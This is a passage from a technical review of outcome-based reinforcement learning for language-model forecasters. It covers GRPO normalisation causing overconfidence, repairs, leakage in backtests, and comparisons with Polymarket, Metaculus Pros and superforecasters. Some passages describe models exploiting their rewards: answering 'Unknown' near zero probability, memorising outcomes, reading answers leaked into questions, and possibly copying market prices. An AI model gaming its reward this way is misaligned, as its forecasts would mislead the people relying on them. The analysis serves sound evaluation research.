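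Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated the problem in a setting where they knew the true probabilities. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and gave each category a randomly chosen frequency of "yes". A minimal model learnt one probability per category, between 1% and 99%, with the logarithmic score as its reward. Under standard GRPO, it eventually predicted 99% for every category with a true frequency above one half and 1% for every category below. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, it learnt the true frequencies almost exactly.

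They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real biological experiments. It had to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency:

| Training method | Calibration gap, synthetic questions | Calibration gap, gene experiments |
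| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |

In both tests, the two methods were about equally good at identifying the more likely answer, so the share of correct answers alone would not have revealed the fault. Discrimination was worse with the division, because a model that assigns 99% to every likely event can't distinguish an event with a 60% chance from one with a 95% chance.

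The final model trained with standard GRPO in the gene experiment may be worse than one a careful developer would deploy. The model's score on validation questions began to fall early, and Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where it would settle. All their experiments used the logarithmic score. They calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but didn't train a model with it.

Ye and colleagues later tested this on real forecasting questions by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model, with and without the division under both scores. With either score, the division made the model's probabilities progressively worse, although its top choice was right about as often. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the damage was to calibration. Their proof covers questions with more than two answers. On those questions the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between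 answers, but in these runs it made the model overconfident.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) finds the same fault in a related task, where the penalty for a wrong answer rises with the confidence the user demands. If a group of rollouts contains only two different rewards, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so the model receives the same training signal at every confidence level.

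### Repairs

The simplest fix is to leave out the division. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average preserves the direction of the expected update and only makes it smaller, by a quarter with four rollouts. Turtel and colleagues call GRPO without the division Modified GRPO. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. With Modified GRPO, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. Some forecasts should be that extreme because some events are nearly certain, but a forecast of 0% for a possible event is a mistake.

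Other algorithms avoid the division. Turtel and colleagues also used a version of ReMax that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward. Bereket and Leskovec got good calibration from PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, and from RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others.

Without the division, one very bad forecast can dominate an update. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.1% for an event that happens earns −6.9, and a forecast of 0% earns minus infinity. The Brier reward never falls below −1, and Mantic suggests that this bound is why it found training more stable with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one. The normalisation fault can still occur with Brier rewards, as the example above shows.

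Capping the logarithmic score is a less satisfactory fix because, as Ye and colleagues show, the capped score is no longer proper at the extremes. If the score treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a model does best by forecasting 0% for an event with a 0.05% chance. Compared with forecasting 0.05%, the penalty is the same if the event happens, and the score is slightly better if it doesn't.

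### What else goes wrong in training

Turtel and colleagues removed most of the overconfidence, but their Modified GRPO model sometimes wrote gibberish. Some answers switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, including one about how far the quarterback Patrick Mahomes would run in the Super Bowl, and others trailed off into fragments.

The reward depends only on the final probability, so it does not encourage readable reasoning. If a garbled rollout ends in a probability that scores well by chance, the update makes all of its words more likely, including the garbled ones. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy offers limited protection because Turtel and colleagues kept resetting that copy to the current model. The penalty therefore restrains each step, but the changes can still accumulate over many steps.

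They responded by deducting reward for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations. They also cut off very long answers, and could give a bonus for a good explanation. In a larger run with these measures and over 100,000 questions, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Gibberish was rarer, though some broken sentences remained.

Training on the same questions repeatedly causes a different problem. After the first pass, the model may remember what happened, and it then scores best by answering 0% or 100% instead of forecasting. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they showed the model each question once, in chronological order. Lee and colleagues suggest stopping training early for the same reason, and regard near-certain forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

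Repeating training data doesn't always ruin calibration. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes through their gene data, and without the division their model stayed well calibrated on genes it hadn't seen. But developers who can use each question only once can't make up for a small supply by repeating questions.

### Levy's coin-flip experiment

Levy used questions with known answers to test whether a model could learn from random outcomes. He took GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and kept those with answers between 25 and 75. He then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, under three conditions. In the first, the reward measured how close the model came to the correct answer. In the second, Levy treated the answer as a probability and flipped a weighted coin, so a problem with the answer 40 got the label 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. In the third, the baseline, he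 rewarded only the correct format, so the model got no information about the answers.

In one of his first two runs with coin flips, the model did nearly as well as when it was trained on the true answers. In the other, its score was closer to that of a model rewarded only for format. He then repeated the experiment with different random flips. After 512 examples, the model got about 65% of the answers exactly right, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. Training on the true answers gave 75%, and rewarding format alone gave 67.5%.

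Levy concluded that the coin flips were usually worse than no information. The evidence for this is weak, because 65% is only one standard deviation below the format-only result. The 10-point gap to the true answers is more convincing, and it is expected from the sample-size formula, since 512 coin flips are too few to detect an error of less than about 9 points. Counting only exact answers is also a harsh test. An answer of 42 instead of 40 gets no credit, although the mistake would add only 0.0004 to a Brier score.

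A more serious problem with the comparison is that Levy used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With true answers as labels, this is fairly harmless, because the best rollout on a question is always the one closest to the answer and the division doesn't change the order. With coin flips as labels, the division pushes answers above 50 towards 100 and answers below 50 towards 0. The 10-point gap therefore combines the effects of chance and a faulty reward, and the experiment can't separate them.

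Levy also tried outcome training on real questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up versions of Wikipedia articles from before the forecast date. Every run settled into forecasting 50% on all questions, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. He attributed this to the noise in the outcomes.

Noise alone doesn't fully explain the collapse. Unless the answers were evenly split, a model could have beaten a Brier score of 0.25 just by learning how often questions resolve yes, which is about the easiest thing to learn from outcomes. The normalisation fault doesn't obviously explain the collapse either, since it should drive forecasts towards 0% and 100%. The models' failure to recover is easier to explain. Once every rollout forecasts 50%, they all get the same reward, so the advantages are all zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

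In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy says he ran the arithmetic and Wikipedia experiments before Bereket and Leskovec published their result. He regrets leaving the division in and believes it weakens his outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues removed it, as did Mantic, and both improved their models with about 10,000 outcomes. Levy's failures are therefore poor evidence that outcome training can't work, though they show how easily a small run can fail.

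### Prices learn faster, outcomes can correct them

The thesis also claims that a model learns orders of magnitude faster from true probabilities than from outcomes. The sample-size formula supports this. If the label is q itself, a forecast that is off by d always scores exactly d² worse than a forecast of q, so one question is enough to detect the error. A market price is a noisier label than q but usually much less noisy than an outcome. If prices scatter around q with a standard deviation of 10 points, replacing q(1 − q) in the formula with 0.1² gives 64 questions to detect a 5-point error, compared with 1,536 for outcomes.

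Levy's price-trained models learnt quickly. In one pass through 512 questions, the same small model's average logarithmic score against the market price rose from −1.66 to −0.42. Much of that gain probably came from correcting gross errors, because predicting 50% on every question would have scored −0.69. His outcome-trained runs used different questions and a different source of information, so they can't be fairly compared with the price-trained runs to judge which label works better.

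Prices stop helping once the model has learnt the traders' shared mistakes. Lee and colleagues consider estimating an event's probability, q, by averaging the labels of n similar events, and conclude that prices are the better label when n is small and outcomes are better when n is large. If prices have a standard deviation of s and share an error of b, the average of n prices has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n, and the average of n outcomes has one of q(1 − q)/n. With q at 60% and s at 10 points, outcomes become the better label after about 90 similar events if traders share a 5-point error, about 575 if they share a 2-point error, and about 2,300 if they share a 1-point error.

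A model can learn from a mix of market prices and outcomes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict whether company takeovers will go through. When a company announces a deal, the training target gives the market price a weight of 0.3 and the eventual outcome a weight of 0.7. The market's weight falls to zero as the deal nears its end. A market weight of 0.3 roughly halves the variance that comes from the outcome, but the model also learns 30% of any error that traders share.

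Lee and colleagues suggest using a later price as the label for an earlier forecast. For example, a question asked in December might be whether a rocket will reach orbit by June, with an important test in February. The price after the test reflects what happened in it rather than the traders' December guess about it, and is less random than the final result. This could be useful for questions that won't resolve for years, but the model would still learn any mistakes traders make after the test.

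*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reduces noise by rewarding the quality of the model's research instead. It proves that calibrated grades for each stage of the work give the same expected update as the final reward, with less variance. Here, a grade is calibrated if it equals the expected final reward given the work so far.

The paper supports its approach with a check of 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with faulty reasoning picked the correct outcome about as often as attempts without it. The paper concludes that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The result could also mean that the faults the graders checked for have little effect on accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

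## How much have outcome-trained models improved?

Outcome training improved the model in all six experiments below, often to about the accuracy of much larger models. Only two of them compared the trained model with people, and in both, Polymarket traders were more accurate.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training questions | Reward | Test | Before and after | Comparison with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
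| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | Brier | 1,265 Polymarket questions | Brier 0.215 → 0.190 | Polymarket price: 0.151 |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 generated, about 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus Brier | 302 open-ended questions | Better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b after training | None |
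| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Logarithmic | 293 Metaculus questions | Brier 0.247 → 0.179 | None |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Brier | Metaculus AI tournament, spring 2025 | Baseline score 38.6 → 45.8 | None |
| *FutureWorld* | Three models, 3B to 8B | 500 a day for eight days | Brier | 500 live questions | All three improved | None |
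| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | Brier | 230 events | Brier 0.731 → 0.626 (0 to 2 scale) | Market ahead by 0.399 in log score |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because they come from different questions and, in some cases, use different scales. Higher is better for baseline scores but worse for Brier scores.

### Two models measured against Polymarket

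For each of 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close. They gave their 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. Other runs added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles and similar text. The test questions all came later than the training questions. They included whether Southampton would win on 25 February 2025 and whether the day's highest temperature in London would be 37 or 38°F.

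The November 2025 version of the paper gives these results:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| 14B model, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| 14B model, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best version closed about two fifths of the gap to the market. Its improvement of 0.025 is as large as the difference between superforecasters and the public in ForecastBench's 2024 study, though that study used different questions. This version also beat o1, a much larger model that was among the strongest available when the test questions opened.

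The last step, from 0.199 to 0.190, combines more training data with averaging seven forecasts. Averaging probably wasn't the main cause, because a model trained with Modified GRPO on the larger set scored 0.192, apparently with one forecast per question. Some of the total gain may also come from formatting. The researchers scored an answer without a usable probability as 50%, so a model could improve just by learning to always give one.

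Ye and colleagues published the most recent of these experiments in October 2026. Their model searches and reads archived news articles, and can run code, before it forecasts. They tested it on events from March to May 2026 in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark that lets an agent see the news as it stood on each forecast date. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771, and the untrained model did only slightly better, at 0.731.

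Training brought the model's score to 0.626 and raised the share of questions its top answer got right from 41.6% to 50.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger commercial model, scored 0.624 with the same tools at a high reasoning setting.

Ye and colleagues compared the model with the market by taking the logarithm of the probability each gave to the answer that came true, then subtracting the market's from the model's. The average difference was −0.726 before training and −0.399 after. This means the model typically gave the true answer 48% as much probability as the market did before training, and 67% as much after. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap in logarithms is 0.304 to 0.502, so the gap is unlikely to be due to bad luck in the choice of events.

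Ye and colleagues also tested finding evidence separately from using it. They gave several models the articles that the trained agent had collected, and then those from the untrained agent. The trained agent's articles improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When they kept the articles fixed and changed the model, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, though these tests don't show how much of the improvement was better calibration.

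### How a forecaster can profit and still score worse than the market

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading on their test questions. They bought one "yes" share when the model's forecast was above the market price and one "no" share when it was below, adding a cent to each trade for fees. The seven-forecast model made $52 on shares that cost $433, a return of about 12%, even though its Brier score was 0.039 worse than the market's.

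This is possible because the Brier score depends on how far the forecast is from the truth, while the profit on one share depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. Let q be the true probability, p the model's forecast and m the market price. The model's Brier score is worse than the market's by an average of

(p − q)² − (m − q)².

If p is above m, the model buys "yes" and earns an average of q − m − 0.01, no matter how far p is above m.

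Suppose half the questions are like the first row below, and half are like the second:

| Market price | Model's forecast | True probability | Model's extra Brier score | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 0 | 9 cents |
| 95% | 70% | 95% | 0.0625 | −1 cent |

On the first kind of question, the model overshoots the true probability by as much as the market undershoots it, so they score equally. The model still makes money because it correctly bets that the market price is too low. On the second kind, the model's forecast is far off, but betting on it loses only about a cent per share, because a "no" share costs 6 cents and is worth 5 on average. Overall, the model's Brier score is 0.031 worse than the market's, but it earns 4 cents per question, about the same as Turtel and colleagues' model.

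Their results fit this pattern. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets succeeded 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions where the market was confident, its bets did no better than chance.

A model like this can help a forecaster who already has the market price. In the example, a forecast weighted 80% to the market and 20% to the model has an average squared distance from the truth of 0.003, compared with 0.005 for the market alone.

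But the profit is weak evidence that training helped, because o1 made $39 and the untrained model also made money. The profit calculation also assumes that someone would have sold at the last quoted price plus a cent. Turtel and colleagues removed questions with no trading, but a thinly traded market can still show a price that no longer reflects the news. If some of those prices had stayed near 50% since the market opened, any model that read the headlines could appear to make money on them.

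### Catching up with larger models

The experiments without a human comparison mostly test whether a trained model can match larger or newer ones. In the March 2026 post that Thinking Machines published, Mantic reports training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. All the questions were about whether an event would happen before a given date. Before training began, research agents gathered information on each question and put a summary in the prompt. The model then described different ways the event could happen, giving each a weight and a range of dates, and Mantic's software used these to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

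The test used Metaculus's baseline score, which is a rescaled logarithmic score. If a forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p).

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a correct forecast of 100% scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, equivalent to raising the probability it typically gave to the true outcome from 65% to 69%. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. After training, the model scored marginally higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison.

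Mantic kept training after that, but the score stopped improving. Mantic doesn't report how well people did on these questions, so we can't tell whether the plateau was near human performance. The remaining errors may have been too small to correct with 10,000 outcomes, or the base model may have been unable to produce better forecasts.

The trained model was also useful in combination with others. The best average of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model got 40% of the weight partly because its mistakes differed from those of the other models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 usually made similar forecasts, so averaging the two helped little. Mantic appears to have chosen the mixture on the same questions it used to score it, so the exact weights probably wouldn't be optimal on new questions.

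The largest drop in Brier score on yes-or-no questions was in a model that started out weaker. In *Future-as-Label*, Qwen3-32B began with a Brier score of 0.247 on Metaculus questions, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Its logarithmic score of −0.721 was worse than the −0.693 for always answering 50%. One pass of training on 5,120 questions lowered its Brier score to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which is from the same family and seven times larger, scored 0.211 without this training.

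The model's Brier score improved by 0.068 on the questions that people had written for Metaculus, but by only 0.045 on 500 new questions from the automated generator that produced its training questions. Patterns peculiar to the generator's questions, such as how often they resolve yes, are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

### Questions without a list of answers

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trains a model on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model has to come up with an answer and say how likely that answer is to be right. Lucky guesses are therefore rarer than on yes-or-no questions.

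It also creates a problem for the reward. Suppose the model's answer has a probability r of being right and the model states a probability of s. The Brier-style reward is 1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one, which gives an average of

2rs − s².

The average reward is highest, at r², when the model's stated probability s equals its chance of being right r, so the model has an incentive to report its confidence accurately. But when r is small, improving it adds little reward. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% raises the average reward only from 0.01 to 0.04. A model trained this way answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time.

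The researchers added one point for every correct answer, which makes the average reward r + r² under honest forecasting. The same improvement now raises the reward from 0.11 to 0.24, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Because the extra point doesn't depend on s, honest forecasting still gives the highest average reward. Rewarding correct answers alone would also encourage guessing, but it gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. In the experiment, it led to worse Brier scores than stating a probability of zero every time.

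The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, is about a fifteenth the size of gpt-oss-120b but had a better Brier score on 302 questions from May to August 2025, which were the kind it mostly trained on. It named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models. On a different kind of question, 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was clearly better.

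Ye and colleagues tried the same training method on GLM-4.5-Air. Its Brier score on *Forecast-Dojo* went from 0.731 to 0.765, which is slightly worse but within the margin of error. On another benchmark, FutureX, it improved from 0.612 to 0.583. They suggest the method suffers because the model learns from articles that someone else has selected. When the trained model had to do its own research, it used search and other tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. Ye and colleagues are a rival team and used their own version of the method, so their results may understate how well it works.

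### Could later events have helped Mantic's model?

Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. If the training questions were spread evenly, about a third came from after the test period. The test questions were new to the model, but it could still have learned how some of them turned out from the training questions.

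A training question can reveal the answer to a test question. If a test question asks whether a minister will leave office by the end of June 2025, and a training question from October asks whether she will resign by Christmas, the training question reveals that she was still in office at the end of June. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes this as a general difficulty with training forecasters on past events. Each update can leave the model with information about one event that may help it predict another. In the paper's example, a model trains on who won an election and then has to forecast the primaries.

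GRPO reinforces the rollouts and not the prompt, so if a rollout says that the minister stayed in office through the summer and then ends in a good forecast, the model becomes a little more likely to repeat that claim. This is a slow way to learn facts, but the model could more easily pick up broad tendencies, such as how often dramatic events happened in 2025.

There is some evidence that remembered outcomes did not have a large effect. Mantic also trained a version without the research summaries, and it gained only 3 points instead of 7. If remembered outcomes had produced most of the gain, that version should have benefited too. But the summaries for later questions contain later news, so the model may get information about outcomes mainly from them.

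The 7-point improvement is probably mostly real learning. The narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro is much less certain, because even a small leak could account for it and Mantic chose comparison models whose knowledge ended before the tournament. Testing on the autumn 2025 tournament, which Mantic rejected because its questions were poorer, wouldn't have removed the risk of a leak, because the training questions also cover that period. Mantic could settle the matter by training only on questions that resolved before April 2025, or by testing the existing model on questions from 2026.

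### What backtests can show

Five of the six experiments used backtests, meaning tests on questions that had already resolved. Backtests give results immediately but are open to leakage, which Paleka and colleagues describe happening in several ways.

A question's inclusion in a test set can reveal its answer. If a researcher in 2025 tests a model on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not yet be known. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early like this. If a model that would otherwise score 0.20 on these questions gets them all exactly right, its overall score improves by about 0.008, a fifth of the gap between Turtel and colleagues' best model and Polymarket. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem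 by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

Questions written from old news contain another clue to their answers, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question that nobody would have asked beforehand, about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's questions correctly.

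The answer can also appear in the question itself. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, more than 40% of the questions that survived the first checks contained the answer, even though the question writer had been told not to include it. Such leaks inflate a model's score when they occur in a test, but training on questions that still contained them made the model worse at real forecasting, perhaps because it learnt to look for the answer in the question.

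Search engines can also leak information from the future. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date meant little in politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some of those pages had the wrong date, and others were old but ranked highly because of what happened later. A filter can remove the misdated pages but has trouble with the old ones, because they contain nothing new. Turtel and colleagues had another language model check the headlines for information from the future. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* instead uses a fixed archive of news that stops a month before each question resolves, which makes leakage less likely but leaves out news that a human forecaster would have read.

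Finally, a model's training data may include events after the cutoff its developer states. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. It failed to identify the meeting at first, but gave the right date when they told it that its cutoff was November, though it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question. Using only questions from after the model's release is stricter, because developers rarely change a model's weights after release.

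*Future-as-Label* has neither safeguard. Its test begins in February 2025, but the Qwen3 models came out in April 2025 and have no official training-data cutoff. The base model scored about as badly as a constant forecast of 50%, so it clearly wasn't reproducing memorized answers. Training might still have made it rely on partly memorized facts that it hadn't used before. Ye and colleagues rule this out by using only events after their model's release for both training and testing.

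Backtests are still useful, and they are most reliable when they compare the same model before and after training, because both versions get the same questions and articles. A leak then distorts the comparison only if training makes the model better at exploiting it. Comparisons between different models are less reliable, since one may have had access to later news than another.

Comparisons with people are the most vulnerable to leakage. A market price from February 2025 reflects no information from March, but the output of a model tested afterwards might. Leakage usually makes the model look better than it is, so a backtest in which it beats the market needs careful checking and is less convincing than one in which it loses. The finding that Turtel and colleagues' model was less accurate than Polymarket is therefore more reliable than the finding that it made a trading profit.

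Even a backtest without leakage covers only one stretch of history. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong, for an average of 0.41. If several models make extreme forecasts in different directions, one of them will probably rank first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which is especially important when two models score as close together as Mantic's and Gemini 3 Pro.

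### Training on events that haven't happened yet

*FutureWorld* avoids most of these problems by using future events. Every evening at eight, its software gives the models 500 questions that should resolve the next day, drawn from 72 websites. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F on 18 April. Each model must search the web at least once before it forecasts. The software saves the rollouts, looks up the outcomes the following evening, calculates the rewards and updates the models.

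Over five days of observation, the researchers discarded an average of 36% of the questions because their answers weren't available by the scheduled time. At that rate, eight days of training would have provided about 2,600 usable questions.

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every day of training and later tested them all on the same 500 live questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day in all three models. The trained models also improved on a separate daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

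*FutureWorld* is the cleanest evidence that a model can learn something from outcomes within a few days, because no answers could leak. But it doesn't show that the models learnt to forecast for themselves. They could visit Polymarket, Metaculus and betting sites, and copying a price from there would raise their scores just as better reasoning would. Repeating the experiment with those sites blocked would show how much of the gain remains.

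The questions also resolve within about a day, so the models got no practice at forecasting events months away. Ye and colleagues' experiment is more informative about longer forecasts, but it has to rely on a backtest.

### Which results include people

Only two papers in this group, by Turtel and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, compare a trained model with human forecasts on the same questions. In both, the human forecast is a Polymarket price. The traders could see anything they liked up to the moment of the forecast, while the models had headlines or an archive of news. A better-informed model might have come closer to human level, but these results give no reason to think that either model had reached it.

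The other four experiments compare trained models with untrained ones. If a trained model beats o1 or Gemini 3 Pro, we can't infer much about how it compares with superforecasters unless we also know how o1 or Gemini 3 Pro compares with them on the same questions. Xu et al. make a similar point about OpenForecaster-8B, which nobody has yet tested in expert tournaments or with real money.

None of the six compares a trained model with superforecasters. Mantic reports that its system beat the Metaculus community's forecast and most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, but the system used general-purpose models that Mantic had not trained.

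## Have AI forecasters overtaken the best humans, and did outcome training get them there?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and the tests held in 2026 were too small to show which group is ahead. Outcome training probably isn't the main reason, since most of the leading systems whose makers describe them are general-purpose language models inside a scaffold, a program that searches for news, runs tools and combines several forecasts. Outcome training may explain why one small model ranks just below the superforecasters, but its maker's announcement doesn't describe how the model was trained.

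### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The most direct comparison comes from FutureEval, a set of tournaments and leaderboards on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would pass its professional forecasters (Pros) by mid-2027. The projection was for single models with a standard prompt. Teams of specialised bots came close to the Pros much sooner.

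In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 questions that Metaculus had sampled at random from a larger tournament for bots. The questions covered events such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so luck on the 99 questions couldn't help a bot get picked. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

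If the bots gave probability b to what happened and the Pros gave it probability h, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(b/h).

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a 49% chance when the Pros gave it 60%, and a score of −1 means the bots typically gave it 59.4%.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest figures on 1 December:

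| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

(The last interval is calculated from the reported p-value.)

The jump between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about 19 points, or four standard errors, which is far too large to be luck. The change from spring to summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

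The Pros look stronger as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. But each Pro could see the others' forecasts before finalizing their own, so each already had some of the benefit of a group. The bots worked separately, so they probably had more to gain when Metaculus combined them. On its own, the best spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

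The Pros also did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average scores were close. This would happen if the Pros were more confident and usually right, but lost heavily on the few questions they got wrong.

### How close is "no significant difference"?

The summer gap of 0.26 points has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least that large in about 94% of such seasons. But the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data would also fit a true lead of 5 points for either team, which is a quarter of the lead the Pros had in the second quarter of 2025.

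The summer average is closer to zero than the spring average but less precise. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, puts the bots about 1 point behind, with a 95% interval from roughly −4 to 2.

To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The spring result passes this test with a limit of 5 points but not 2, and the summer result fails with either limit. Reducing the margin of error to ±1 point would take about 1,300 questions as noisy as the spring ones, and Metaculus had 99.

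These results also can't show whether bots are about to stall at human level. If there were a practical ceiling at human level, their score would rise to zero and stay there season after season, even as the underlying models kept improving. But we would also see two seasons near zero if the bots were on their way past human level.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

Metaculus Pros aren't necessarily superforecasters. The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

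The institute's p-values for these comparisons are one-sided. Cassi's is 0.41, close to what a tie would give. Two xAI entries have 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's has 0.14. If Google DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, the superforecasters would still show a lead this large about one time in seven. This evidence favors the superforecasters but is too weak to establish that they are better.

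The superforecasters and the AI systems never answered the same questions. The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered newer questions since. To compare them, the institute adjusts their scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market.

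Dominus (2026) reconstructs these scores from the benchmark's public data and code in a forum post, *The Copier Line*. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions put to the superforecasters had resolved. The superforecasters' Brier score on them was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's difference from the market on its own questions was −0.0220, so it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named AI system to do so. But the 95% intervals overlap heavily (−0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters, −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi), so the order could easily be luck.

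The benchmark therefore compares how far each forecaster beat the market of its own time. If traders have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because many now use AI themselves, the market is harder to beat and the comparison is unfair to Cassi. If the newer questions come from markets with less trading, the comparison could be unfair to the superforecasters. The humans also had a different mix of questions from the AI systems, and most forecasters do better against the market on questions where the price is uncertain. This distortion looks small, since correcting for it moves the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

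On market questions, the superforecasters' score on the benchmark's 0-to-100 index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score hadn't changed. The index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, and the newer ones were harder. Someone who compared an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters were still well ahead. The harder questions lower everyone's score together, so they can't by themselves have changed who was first. In April the best AI system scored 75.8 on market questions, and in August a newer Cassi entry scored 76.6.

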